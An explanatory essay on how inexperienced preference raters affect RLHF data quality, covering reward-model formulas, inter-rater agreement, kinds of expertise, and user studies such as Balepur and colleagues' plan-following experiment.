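# Preference raters who judge AI outputs for tasks they have never done

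## What preference raters do and what counts as experience of a task

A preference rater is a person who looks at two or more outputs from an AI model and records which is better, or gives each one a score. AI companies pay for these judgements and use them to train and test their models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs that workers on outside platforms do for it. The best-known training method that relies on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to produce the outputs that raters' choices suggest people prefer.

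People ask AI models for help with almost anything, so raters may have to judge answers to problems they have never had. For example, someone who has never run a household may compare two household budgets, and someone whose parents are in good health may compare two pieces of advice on dementia. It is not obvious whether this makes the preference data worse, or how, or by how much.

In an invented example, a parent with a full-time job, two school-age children and a mother with dementia asks a model for a weekly plan and gets two. The first is tidy and fills every hour from six in the morning, alternating visits to the mother with school runs and including a slot for exercise. The second is plainer. It sets times for the few things that cannot move, leaves two afternoons empty, and names who could step in if the mother refuses to get dressed or the school rings about a fever. The rater has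 a few minutes to read both plans and cannot try either one for a week. Someone who has looked after a parent with dementia might see at once that the first plan leaves no room for a day when something goes wrong, but carers differ, and some would want the structure.

### How a choice becomes a change in the model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the process in detail for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to imitate those answers. For each prompt, a contractor then ranked four to nine outputs. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the recorded choice between the two outputs in a pair is a preference label.

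The contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts. Their instructions were to infer what the user wanted and, in borderline cases, to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant helping them with the task. The researchers stopped asking them whether an output was potentially harmful because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

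The researchers also told contractors that they should generally skip items for which they lacked the expertise. Some contractors still put simple foreign-language prompts through a translation service instead of skipping them, even though they plainly lacked the language. The rule seems even weaker for the care plans, since anyone can read a timetable and few people would think themselves unqualified to judge one. To pass screening, candidates had to rank outputs as the researchers would and show that they could recognise and handle sensitive content, but none of the four criteria concerned whether they had done the kinds of task that users were asking about. Most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, to save money.

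Rating forms differ between operations. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie, the latter from early work on Anthropic's Claude. On the second scale, a rater who cannot tell the care plans apart still has to favor one. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which output won, so a nearly indifferent choice and a firm one can enter the training data as the same label.

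Labels cover only the outputs that somebody has rated. To score new ones, developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts from the text which output raters would choose. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, derives the usual method from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose each output has a hidden strength, a positive number, and call the strengths of outputs A and B *a* and *b*. The chance that a rater prefers A is then

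P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Neural networks more naturally produce scores that can be negative, so the method replaces each strength with the exponential of a score. If A has score *r* and B has score *s*, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s − r))

The reward model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Say the model gives the tidy plan 1.5 and the plainer plan 0.5. The gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater picks the tidy plan is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The training penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. It is about 0.31 if the rater chose the tidy plan and 1.31 if the rater chose the plainer one. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over many labels. If raters chose the tidy plan in 73 of 100 labels on this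 pair alone, a gap of almost exactly 1 fits best.

The formula does not represent why those 73 people chose as they did. They may have known that the plan would work, or they may have liked how it looked. The reward model also applies what it has learned to plans that nobody has rated, so if raters tend to prefer full timetables, unrated plans that have them will tend to score well.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour. No person rates anything at this stage. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, but they learn from the same labels. Lambert objects that a single number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format,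 length and taste with the rater's psychology and the effects of the rating screen, and that developers then train hard to maximise it.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their reward models had merely learned the quirks of particular contractors. They split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. So the preferences carried over to other people whom OpenAI had recruited in the same way. The test could not show whether they would also carry over to people who had done the tasks.

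### Measuring whether raters agree

Studies of raters nearly always report how much the raters agree, and the simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two raters make the same choice. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, this was 72.6% among the contractors who produced the training data and 77.3% among a second group of contractors who had not been screened.

Raw percentages flatter raters, because people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

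kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, then 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.45. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, the researchers and their hired raters made the same choice 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries. Random guessing would have produced 25% agreement, so the kappas are roughly 0.17 and 0.28. Chance agreement also rises when one answer is popular. If two raters each pick the tidy plan 90% of the time, for unrelated reasons, they will agree 82% of the time and their kappa will be zero.

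This form of kappa is for two raters. OpenTrain's *Sourcing RLHF preference data that works*, a data vendor's guide, recommends Fleiss' kappa for larger groups and Krippendorff's alpha for graded scores. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can treat scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5, and it still works when some ratings are missing.

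For numerical scores, many studies instead use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the items being judged rather than from differences between raters or noise. An ICC of 0.3 means that 30% of the variation comes from the items and 70% from the raters and noise. Some papers report the ICC for a single rater and others for the average of a panel, and the panel figure can be much higher. If one rater's ICC is 0.3, the average of ten such raters has an ICC of about 0.81.

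All these measures compare raters with one another, so they detect random error, which varies from person to person and shrinks as labels accumulate, but cannot detect shared bias, where many raters make the same mistake. A hundred people who have never cared for anyone could choose the tidy plan across many such pairs, with a kappa near 1, and all be wrong about which plan would still work at the end of the week.

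### Four things that "expertise" can mean

A developer who wants better raters usually looks for experts, but "expert" can refer to four different qualifications. First-hand experience means having done the task oneself, paid or unpaid. A daughter who ran such a week for three years has it. Lived experience is broader and means having been in the situation, either as the person doing the work or as the person affected. The mother has it, and so does a grandchild who grew up in the house, though neither ever planned the week. Credentialed expertise is knowledge that a degree, licence or job title certifies, such as a geriatric nurse's. Training in rating is practice at judging outputs, such as applying a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria) consistently from day to day.

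One person can have all four. Anyone with first-hand experience also has lived experience, but a person can have any one of the other three alone. An inexperienced rater is someone with neither first-hand nor lived experience of the task, even if they have degrees or have produced thousands of labels.

Some projects distinguish between some kinds of experience. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, the organisers required a relevant education, practical work in the field and familiarity with language models. They then trained those they chose, using obviously good texts, obviously bad ones and borderline cases with notes on how to reason about them. Other projects group different kinds of experience together. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) relied on six raters with "backgrounds in mental health":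 two PhD researchers, two licensed counsellors and two data annotators who had labelled mental health data before. The paper bases the credibility of the ratings on professional qualifications and roles, which do not include having been a patient. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continued training of large models, gives clinicians, financial analysts and legal practitioners as its examples of domain experts. All three are professions, so the examples leave out experience that needs no licence, such as looking after one's own mother.

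Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, examined how common these habits are. They searched a large computer-science bibliography for papers with phrases such as "domain expert" and "non-expert" in the title, and kept 112 that described building a machine-learning system. They found that 51 of these did not explicitly state what made someone an expert or a non-expert. For 29 papers, they could not infer a definition from the rest of the text either. The definitions they could infer were sometimes weak. In one 2003 paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

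When papers did give grounds for calling someone an expert, they usually cited a profession (31 papers), education or certification (30) or time spent working in a field (20). The categories Díaz and Smith drew from the papers do not include having lived through a situation. They also found that researchers mostly used experts to supply data or facts and seldom let them help decide what a system should do; experts helped formulate the problem in four cases. The review is limited as evidence about preference raters because it covers machine learning in general, includes some papers from the 1990s, and relies on a title search, which misses work that discusses expertise only in the body. It does show that readers can learn very little from the description "expert-labelled" unless the paper says what kind of expert labelled the data.

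*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is a proposed framework for documenting who labelled a dataset and how. It argues for a wider definition of expertise. People readily accept that medical professionals should label medical images, because working in a field teaches people about it. Living with a problem, or close to it, also teaches people about it, so it should count equally as expertise. Women, for example, experience more sexual harassment online than men do, and among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely to call it abuse. A project that labels harassment therefore has reason to ask what its raters have been through. Demographic categories are a poor substitute for asking, though. The framework cites work by Waseem in which the useful perspective came from feminist and antiracist activists, whom those categories would not have identified.

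The closest Díaz and Smith come to a direct test is a study by Patton and colleagues of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Social work graduate students trained for the task and people from the community both labelled the posts. Their labels diverged significantly, and Díaz and Smith add that the community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed. This is good evidence that credentials and rating practice do not substitute for local knowledge. It is weaker evidence about the final product because, as Díaz and Smith concede, nobody knows how the differences affected a model trained on the labels.

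Díaz and colleagues also report a case in which expertise led to errors. Aroyo and Welty asked people whether a given sentence expressed a medical relation. Medical experts wrongly said yes more often than lay people did, because they already knew the relation to be true and read it into the sentence. An experienced carer could make the same kind of mistake with the care plans, by mentally filling in a gap that would leave a first-time carer stuck.

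### What a label is for

A label is degraded if it serves its purpose less well, and that purpose depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such roles: extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every case themselves. A good label is the one the designer would have given, and the designer may overrule any other. Coyne places InstructGPT under this model because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and favoured candidates who agreed with them. Inexperience then matters only if it makes a rater's judgement differ from the designer's. If nobody on the design team has cared for a parent either, an inexperienced rater may match their judgement perfectly and give a label that is flawless by this standard to a plan that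 fails in practice. The designers can avoid this problem if what they prefer is whatever actually works, which Coyne calls nested content. In that case they should choose raters who can tell what works.

On the evidence model, a label is evidence about something that the designers do not decide. It may concern a fact, such as whether the plan leaves enough time to get the mother to the clinic. An inexperienced rater lacks grounds for judging this and may get it wrong, which is the problem that most people have in mind. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they are able to know, to argue that often only people in the relevant situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. But the label may instead be evidence of what a community thinks or likes, as in an opinion poll. An individual rater then needs no qualification, and the only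 possible fault is in the pool of raters, which may include too few carers to reflect the intended population.

The authority model treats raters as something like a small legislature. Their choices bind the designers because the raters are a random or representative group of the public and the designers have agreed to be bound. The model suits questions that reasonable people keep disagreeing about and no independent standard can settle. Under this model, inexperience is no more an error in a rater than in a juror. Picking only carers could weaken the group's claim to speak for everyone, and leaving carers out would weaken it too.

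The choice of model also affects whether agreement between raters is a good test. Coyne argues that it makes sense to look for high agreement when raters extend the designers' judgement or report facts, but not when they represent a population, whose members have no reason to agree. On this account, a company that removes dissenting raters and then claims that the public decided has kept the decision for itself.

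Coyne recommends breaking a judgement into parts and collecting each from suitable people. The judgement of the care plans is quite easy to divide. The designer can decide whether a plan should be a table or prose. Whether the planned week would work in practice is a question of fact, which someone who has lived such a week seems better placed to answer. Neither a designer nor a nurse has special standing to say how much of their own life a parent ought to give up for their mother. A rater asked only which plan is better might be answering any of these questions, and the label does not record which. Coyne suspects that this vagueness, which is common in published rating instructions, partly explains why raters so often disagree.

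## When theory says a person can judge work they could not do

The main theoretical defence of inexperienced raters is that recognising a good result is often easier than producing one. Sudoku is a standard example. Solving a puzzle can mean trying many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid, as Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but a visitor can quickly tell whether it works. If most requests to AI models are like this, a rater who has never done a task may still pick the better answer.

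### The simulated backflip

RLHF grew partly out of this idea. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a way to train AI on tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot necessarily demonstrate. One of their tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a body like Hopper's, and it is unclear how to write a formula that rewards one. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. After 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports double backflips from 300 comparisons. Its reward model had to evaluate a whole stretch of movement, because no single moment shows how many times the robot has turned.

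We can learn little about lay raters from the backflip, though, because the researchers gave that feedback themselves. Outside contractors compared clips of more standard tasks, such as making simulated robots walk or swim and playing Atari games. Most had never seen the simulations, and they took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 labels per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also compared the contractors with a program that always knew which clip had scored higher. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On Atari, 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 3,300 from the program.

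These contractors had help that many raters of AI answers lack. The researchers told them what counted as good. In Hopper's standard task, for instance, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. They also told contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before rating it, because it is often hard to tell from a short clip what a game is about, especially for someone who has never played it. Even so, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level of one game, Qbert, and the researchers suspected that short clips of it were confusing.

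The experiment is good evidence that people can judge work they cannot do when its quality is visible and somebody has explained what to look for. A household budget is harder to judge. It is good if the money lasts until December, and a rater given two budgets and no instructions has to work out what would make the money run out.

### Learning a practice through talk

Some people who have never done a task know a lot about it because they have spent years with those who do it. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), the Cardiff University sociologists Collins and Evans call this interactional expertise, which means fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the task. On their account, someone who talks with cyclists for long enough can come to understand cycling, even though talking doesn't teach them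 to ride a bicycle.

Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, makes the strongest version of the claim, that fluent non-practitioners can make practical judgements as good as those of practitioners. He argues that modern organisations depend on this. Managers of large scientific projects have to direct specialists whose jobs they cannot do, and some sports coaches never played at a high level. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued with Collins about this for over two decades, held that only people who are highly skilled at a practice can understand it. Collins replied that, if this were true, such coaches could not do their jobs.

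If Collins is right, a hospice volunteer who has never looked after a dying relative might be a good judge of advice for people looking after one.

Collins himself is an example of someone with this kind of knowledge. He could not have built a gravitational-wave detector, but he spent years among the physicists who were building one, LIGO. In 2000 he argued with its director, Barry Barish, about whether they understood the sources of noise well enough to build a machine with arms 4 kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down to the required level, and that the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the full-size detector would need in order to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new set-up could produce noise that the prototype had not shown,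 although he considered this a tedious technical matter rather than a fundamental one.

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with the imitation game. A judge puts written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who is pretending to, and tries to identify the pretender. According to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision by talking to them about colour. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade in the field, but the conditions made this easier. The organisers banned mathematical questions, judges did not ask personal ones such as who had supervised his PhD, and the dialogues were edited to remove obvious signs of style.

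Passing such a game shows that a person can talk like a practitioner, which is not quite the same as being able to judge the work. When Collins later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, he got into a heated disagreement with the physicists. Collins and Evans describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, ran a version closer to what preference raters do, because the judges saw finished texts and could not ask questions. Eight blind and eight sighted people each described crossing a street at traffic lights, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Three groups then judged whether each account was genuine: 46 blind people, 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and 136 other sighted people without frequent contact with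 blind people. The specialists had a master's degree in the subject and 13 years' experience on average.

The researchers used a statistic called d′, which is 0 for pure guessing, to measure how well judges told real from fake. On accounts of crossing the street blind, the blind judges scored 0.94, the specialists 0.68 and the other sighted judges 0.44. With these scores, a judge who favoured neither answer would be right about 68%, 63% and 59% of the time. The blind judges did clearly better than the other sighted judges. The specialists' advantage over the other sighted judges was small for people with 13 years of experience, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.076), though with only 39 specialists the study may have been too small to detect a real difference. Length may also have helped the sighted judges, since the genuine accounts averaged 338 words and the faked ones 184.

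In the reverse condition, sighted judges could tell real accounts of crossing by sight from accounts blind people made up, with a d′ of 0.67. This conflicts with earlier imitation games, in which blind people were good at passing as sighted. It also conflicts with the explanation Arsal and colleagues had expected to confirm, that blind people can do this because they hear sighted people talk all their lives. Blind judges, who had heard the same talk, did not do reliably better than chance at spotting the fakes. However, judges only had to recognise who was speaking, not decide which way of crossing the street was safer, so these scores are only indirect evidence about raters.

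Ordinary raters probably have some interactional expertise, since Collins and Evans think weak forms of it are everywhere. Men and women learn a good deal about each other's lives just by talking, and an adult who has never run a household has probably heard a parent worry about bills. But the strong form takes years of immersion, and Collins doubts that even this lets people imagine some bodily experiences, such as giving birth. Collins and Evans also warn that a clear explanation of a science can make readers feel they understand it when they do not. AI models write clear explanations of almost anything, so a rater who reads two well-written answers may overestimate their own ability to choose between them.

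### When checking is hard

Checking work can be harder than producing it. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Sudoku is a misleading example because it belongs to NP, a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check by definition. Everyday experience may be misleading in a similar way, because people prefer to delegate jobs whose results they can check.

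A customer who cannot tell whether a program will stop can still send it back and ask for a simpler one. A flaw that is hard to find may also be easy to confirm once somebody points it out. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who worked on the backflip experiment, says that evaluation is easier than generation, but also that people are bad at finding all the bugs in code. He suggests having a second AI model point out possible bugs, so the person only has to decide whether each one is real.

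I think this reply works better for software customers than for preference raters.

A rater comparing two answers usually has to pick one, often with nobody to point out the flaws in either. Training the model makes this harder, because the flaws that remain afterward will tend to be ones that raters miss.

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as a picture frame, before paying. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as a mattress, only by using it. With a credence good, such as a vitamin supplement, they may never find out, because they cannot know how they would have felt without it. AI answers vary in the same way. A rater can check at once whether a poem rhymes. It takes a month of dinners to find out whether a meal plan suits a family with a fussy four-year-old, so collecting ratings after use could help. It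 would help much less with advice on preventing falls, since a person who follows the advice and doesn't fall might not have fallen without it.

Raters can spot other flaws by reading the output, but only if they know what usually goes wrong. Suppose a household budget adds up correctly and covers rent, food, transport and savings for each month, but leaves out bills that come once a year, such as car insurance or school uniforms. Someone who has run a household may look for those bills straight away. An inexperienced rater might not think to look, but would probably accept the omission as a flaw if somebody mentioned it.

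### Judging an attempt against the best possible one

What a rater knows about a task also matters in formal accounts of how people choose. Most RLHF methods assume that people prefer whichever attempt has earned more reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe an alternative called the regret model, in which people prefer the attempt that falls less far short of the best possible one. For a single step,

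regret = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

Here *s* is the situation and *a* is the action taken. V\*(s) is the total reward that someone could expect from that point on by making perfect decisions, and Q\*(s, a) is what they could expect if they took action *a* first and decided perfectly afterwards. The regret of a whole attempt is the sum over its steps. The chance that a rater prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 is then

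P(1 beats 2) = σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve that turns score gaps into probabilities in a reward model.

The paper illustrates this with a car on a grid that loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and gains 50 points for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is ten moves away, so the best possible total is 40. In the first three moves, one driver collects two coins while heading away from the goal, and another drives straight towards it. The coin collector now has −1 point and the direct driver −3, so a rater who counts only the points so far will favour the coin collector. But the coin collector is 13 moves from the goal and can finish with at most 36 points, a regret of 4. The direct driver can still finish with 40, a regret of zero. The regret model predicts that about 98% of raters will choose the direct driver.

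Anyone can count the coins, but to judge regret, a rater has to know where the goal is and the best route from each car's position. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could show raters the regret figures in one experiment only because they knew the reward function, which is unknown in real projects. A rater who has never done a task has to guess V\*. If they do not know that the direct road is closed further on, they will confidently choose the wrong car. Similarly, someone who imagines a week without emergencies may see the empty afternoons in a care plan as waste.

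The regret model also separates good decisions from good luck. In another of the paper's examples, cars can enter a tunnel that sends them to a random exit, one of which carries a 50-point penalty. A lucky driver who takes the tunnel can end up better off than a careful driver. The regret model still ranks the careful driver higher, but a rater can only judge that way if they know how often the tunnel leads to the penalty.

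Most language model training treats a whole answer as a single step, which largely removes the differences between these models of preference. The two answers being compared respond to the same prompt, so V\* is the same for both and cancels out. Inexperienced raters may therefore be able to say which of two answers is better without knowing how good an answer could be. This does not help them score a single answer out of ten, because there is no second V\* to cancel the first. Nor does it help much when an answer's value depends on what the user does next, because the rater must then judge how well the user could continue from each answer.

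### Random error and shared bias

Two groups of raters can be right equally often and still produce data of very different quality. A small extension of the reward-model formula shows how:

P(A chosen) = σ(β(qA − qB) + b(sA − sB))

In this formula, *q* is an output's real quality and *s* is its surface appeal, such as a neat layout or a confident tone. β is the rater's sensitivity to quality, and *b* is how much surface appeal sways them.

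If output A is better than output B by one unit and both are equally appealing, a rater with a β of 1.39 chooses A 80% of the time. A rater with a β of 0.49 chooses A 62% of the time, and one with a β of zero chooses A 50% of the time. A low β therefore produces random error, which more labels can overcome as long as β is above zero.

Suppose B is the more appealing output. The rater will usually choose B when *b* times the gap in appeal is larger than β times the gap in quality. If many raters have a similar *b*, they share a bias. If instead half the raters like long answers and half like short ones, their biases will tend to cancel.

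Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that one experienced rater is right on 80% of pairs and each inexperienced rater on 62%. If every pair is equally hard and the inexperienced raters err independently, the chance that a majority of 11 is right is the chance that at least six of them are:

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.62^k × 0.38^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11

This comes to 79.6%. With 13 raters it is 81.5%, slightly better than the experienced rater, and the choice between them depends mostly on price.

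But the 62% could be an average. Suppose each inexperienced rater is right 71% of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 35% of the time on the rest, where a surface cue misleads them. Each rater is still right 62% of the time overall, but voting helps much less.

| Raters voting | Right, if all pairs are equally hard | Right, if a cue misleads on a quarter of pairs | Right on the misleading quarter alone |
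|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 35% |
| 11 | 79.6% | 73.7% | 14.9% |
| 13 | 81.5% | 74.3% | 12.9% |
| 101 | about 99% | 75.0% | about 0.1% |

Accuracy peaks at 75.6% with 29 raters and then falls towards 75%, so no number of these raters can match the experienced one. On the misleading pairs, adding two more raters always lowers accuracy. The experienced rater's 80% might also be an average of this kind, in which case adding more experienced raters would improve accuracy only up to a limit.

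The rater model reproduces these figures with a β of 0.14 and a *b* of 0.76 if the better output is always one unit better, and is one unit more appealing on three quarters of the pairs and one unit less appealing on the rest. Such raters judge mostly by appeal, and the ceiling of 75% is the share of pairs on which the better output is also the more appealing one. Two of these raters would make the same choice 57.7% of the time, compared with 52.9% for two raters who each have a 62% chance of being right on every pair, so a company that chose between the two groups by measuring agreement would pick the biased one.

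Developers often collect only one label per pair, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, but a reward model pools labels from many similar pairs, so much the same problem arises. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption accounts for slips of attention but not for a cue that misleads nearly every rater.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes what happens to a shared bias in training. It presents a hypothesis about raters under stress, without data, but the arithmetic would be the same for inexperience. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from affected raters, and the bias shifts those raters' choices by δ, the average shifts by *f* times δ. When 20% of labels shift by 15 percentage points, a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47, however many labels there are.

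Raters who share an employer, a region or a set of instructions may also make correlated judgements, which would make the independent votes in the calculation above too optimistic. For *N* raters in groups of size *n*, with a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent raters is

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample size is about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters directly. The correlation does not change the size of the average bias, but it makes estimates of the average less precise.

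A reward model that fits the 53–47 split exactly gives the favoured output an extra 0.12 points. In the last stage of training, a penalty of strength λ keeps the language model close to its starting behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that, at the ideal optimum, the bias multiplies the odds of the favoured output over the other by exp(0.12 / λ). If λ is 0.1, a shift of three percentage points among the raters makes those odds about 3.3 times higher.

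## Experiments where people choose an answer and then try to use it

Researchers can test whether people can pick the better of two answers by asking them to choose one and then having people use both. This costs far more than collecting opinions, and few have done it. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on AI-written step-by-step plans for answering questions.

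### Choosing a plan and then following one

The researchers collected 150 maths word problems and 150 trivia questions. All took several steps to answer, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had got them wrong without a plan. AI models then wrote two plans for each question, 600 in total. The researchers prompted the models for plans that differed in detail, length and strategy and did not give away the answer.

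The 126 users came from university courses and online forums. On a typical question, a user read both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie. The software then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice. They followed it one step at a time, using a calculator for maths or a search tool for trivia, and had three minutes to answer. The experiment produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to use a plan.

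In this experiment, users randomly received either the plan they had picked or the one they had rejected. Random assignment matters because people who follow a plan they like may do well for reasons other than the plan's quality, such as confidence or effort. If users chose well, they should have done better with the plan they had picked.

Nobody could try both plans for a question, since they would know the answer after the first. Different people therefore used each plan, and a good plan might by chance go to weaker users. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. An item here is a question combined with one of its plans. In simplified form, the chance that a user answers correctly at the first attempt is

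P(correct) = σ(γ(θ − β))

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. The curve σ is the same one used in reward models.

Suppose γ is 1, plan A has a difficulty of 0 and plan B has a difficulty of 1. A strong user, with a skill of 1, succeeds 73% of the time with A and 50% with B. A weak user, with a skill of −1, succeeds 27% of the time with A and 12% with B. Plan A is better for both. But if only weak users got A and only strong users got B, the raw success rates would be 27% and 50%, and B would look better. Item response theory avoids this mistake by estimating each user's skill from all the questions they tried. The researchers' version also uses the time that correct answers took. The plan with the lower difficulty, β, counts as the more helpful of the two for a question.

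They then checked how often various predictors picked the more helpful plan. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Predictor | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority choice | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's choice | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Which plan worked better when GPT-4o followed it | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Reward model: QRM | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Reward model: GRM | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Reward model: Skywork | 51.3% | 53.3% |
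| Reward model: Nemotron | 60.0% | 50.7% |
| Reward model: InternLM2 | 57.3% | 52.7% |
| Reward model: ArmoRM | 56.7% | 52.0% |

No predictor reached 63% accuracy. With 150 questions in each subject, chance alone can move a figure by about eight percentage points either way, so most of these results, including both figures for users, are hard to tell apart from guessing. The reward models generally did better at predicting which plan users would prefer, with accuracy between 53% and 67%.

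These figures may make people look worse at choosing than they are, because the measure of helpfulness is noisy, with only about seven attempts per plan. Suppose users answer correctly 80% of the time with one plan and 60% with the other. If seven people try each plan, the better one will come out ahead about 79% of the time, with ties broken at random. Someone who always chose the better plan would then score only about 79%. Solving times add some information, but many pairs of plans probably differ by less than 20 percentage points.

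Another of the study's analyses avoids the problem by comparing users' accuracy and speed when they happened to get the plan they had picked with their accuracy and speed when they got the other one. The results rarely differed. This also counts against the idea that users chose plans that suited them personally, if not people in general.

However, these users had experience with this kind of task, since anyone on a university course has solved word problems and looked things up online. If people with that experience still can't tell which plan will help them, hiring raters who have done the task may not be enough. Raters might also need to try the particular answer before judging it.

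### What drew the votes

Users preferred plans with fewer steps. They also preferred trivia plans that repeated more of the question's words and maths plans with a repetitive vocabulary, perhaps because "find x, find y" looks orderly. Balepur and colleagues tested five such features, which together explained 12% of the variation in votes in maths and 14% in trivia, but none of the variation in helpfulness in maths and 5% in trivia.

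Shorter plans did help users more in trivia, so brevity was sometimes a useful guide. The AI judges, however, favoured trivia plans with more steps. The five features explained 58% of the variation in the AI judges' preferences in trivia and 37% in maths, far more than for users, and cues like these can produce a shared bias.

Similar cues seem to matter in ordinary conversations with AI models. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen (2026) analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people, who had also said how much they cared about seven qualities of a response. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of those seven qualities. Nobody measured what happened when people used the responses, so length and formatting may sometimes have been useful.

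Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. In one maths question, users had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game, given that she scored 345 points in 15 games and made four free throws and five two-pointers per game. Most users chose a plan that started from the season's total. The other plan started by dividing to get 23 points per game, then subtracted 4 for free throws and 10 for two-pointers, leaving 9 points, or three three-pointers. Users succeeded in 30% of attempts with the popular plan and in all attempts with the other. The researchers suspect that people chose the more familiar method, which would mean that experience can mislead as well as help.

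Other flaws appeared only when people used the plans. One trivia question asked for notable works by the film-maker Andrew Stanton. Users preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned his "major films". Five people typed the more exciting phrase into the search tool and got an irrelevant page. Someone who had used that search tool a lot might have predicted this, but general knowledge of films would not have helped much.

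Even a plan with no mistakes could fail. In 100 failed attempts on particularly unhelpful plans, the researchers found that people and GPT-4o had mostly carried out a correct step badly. For example, one user counted six letters in "Jessica", which has seven. A care plan could fail in the same way if every instruction is sensible but the person following it has slept only four hours.

### Students and programmers

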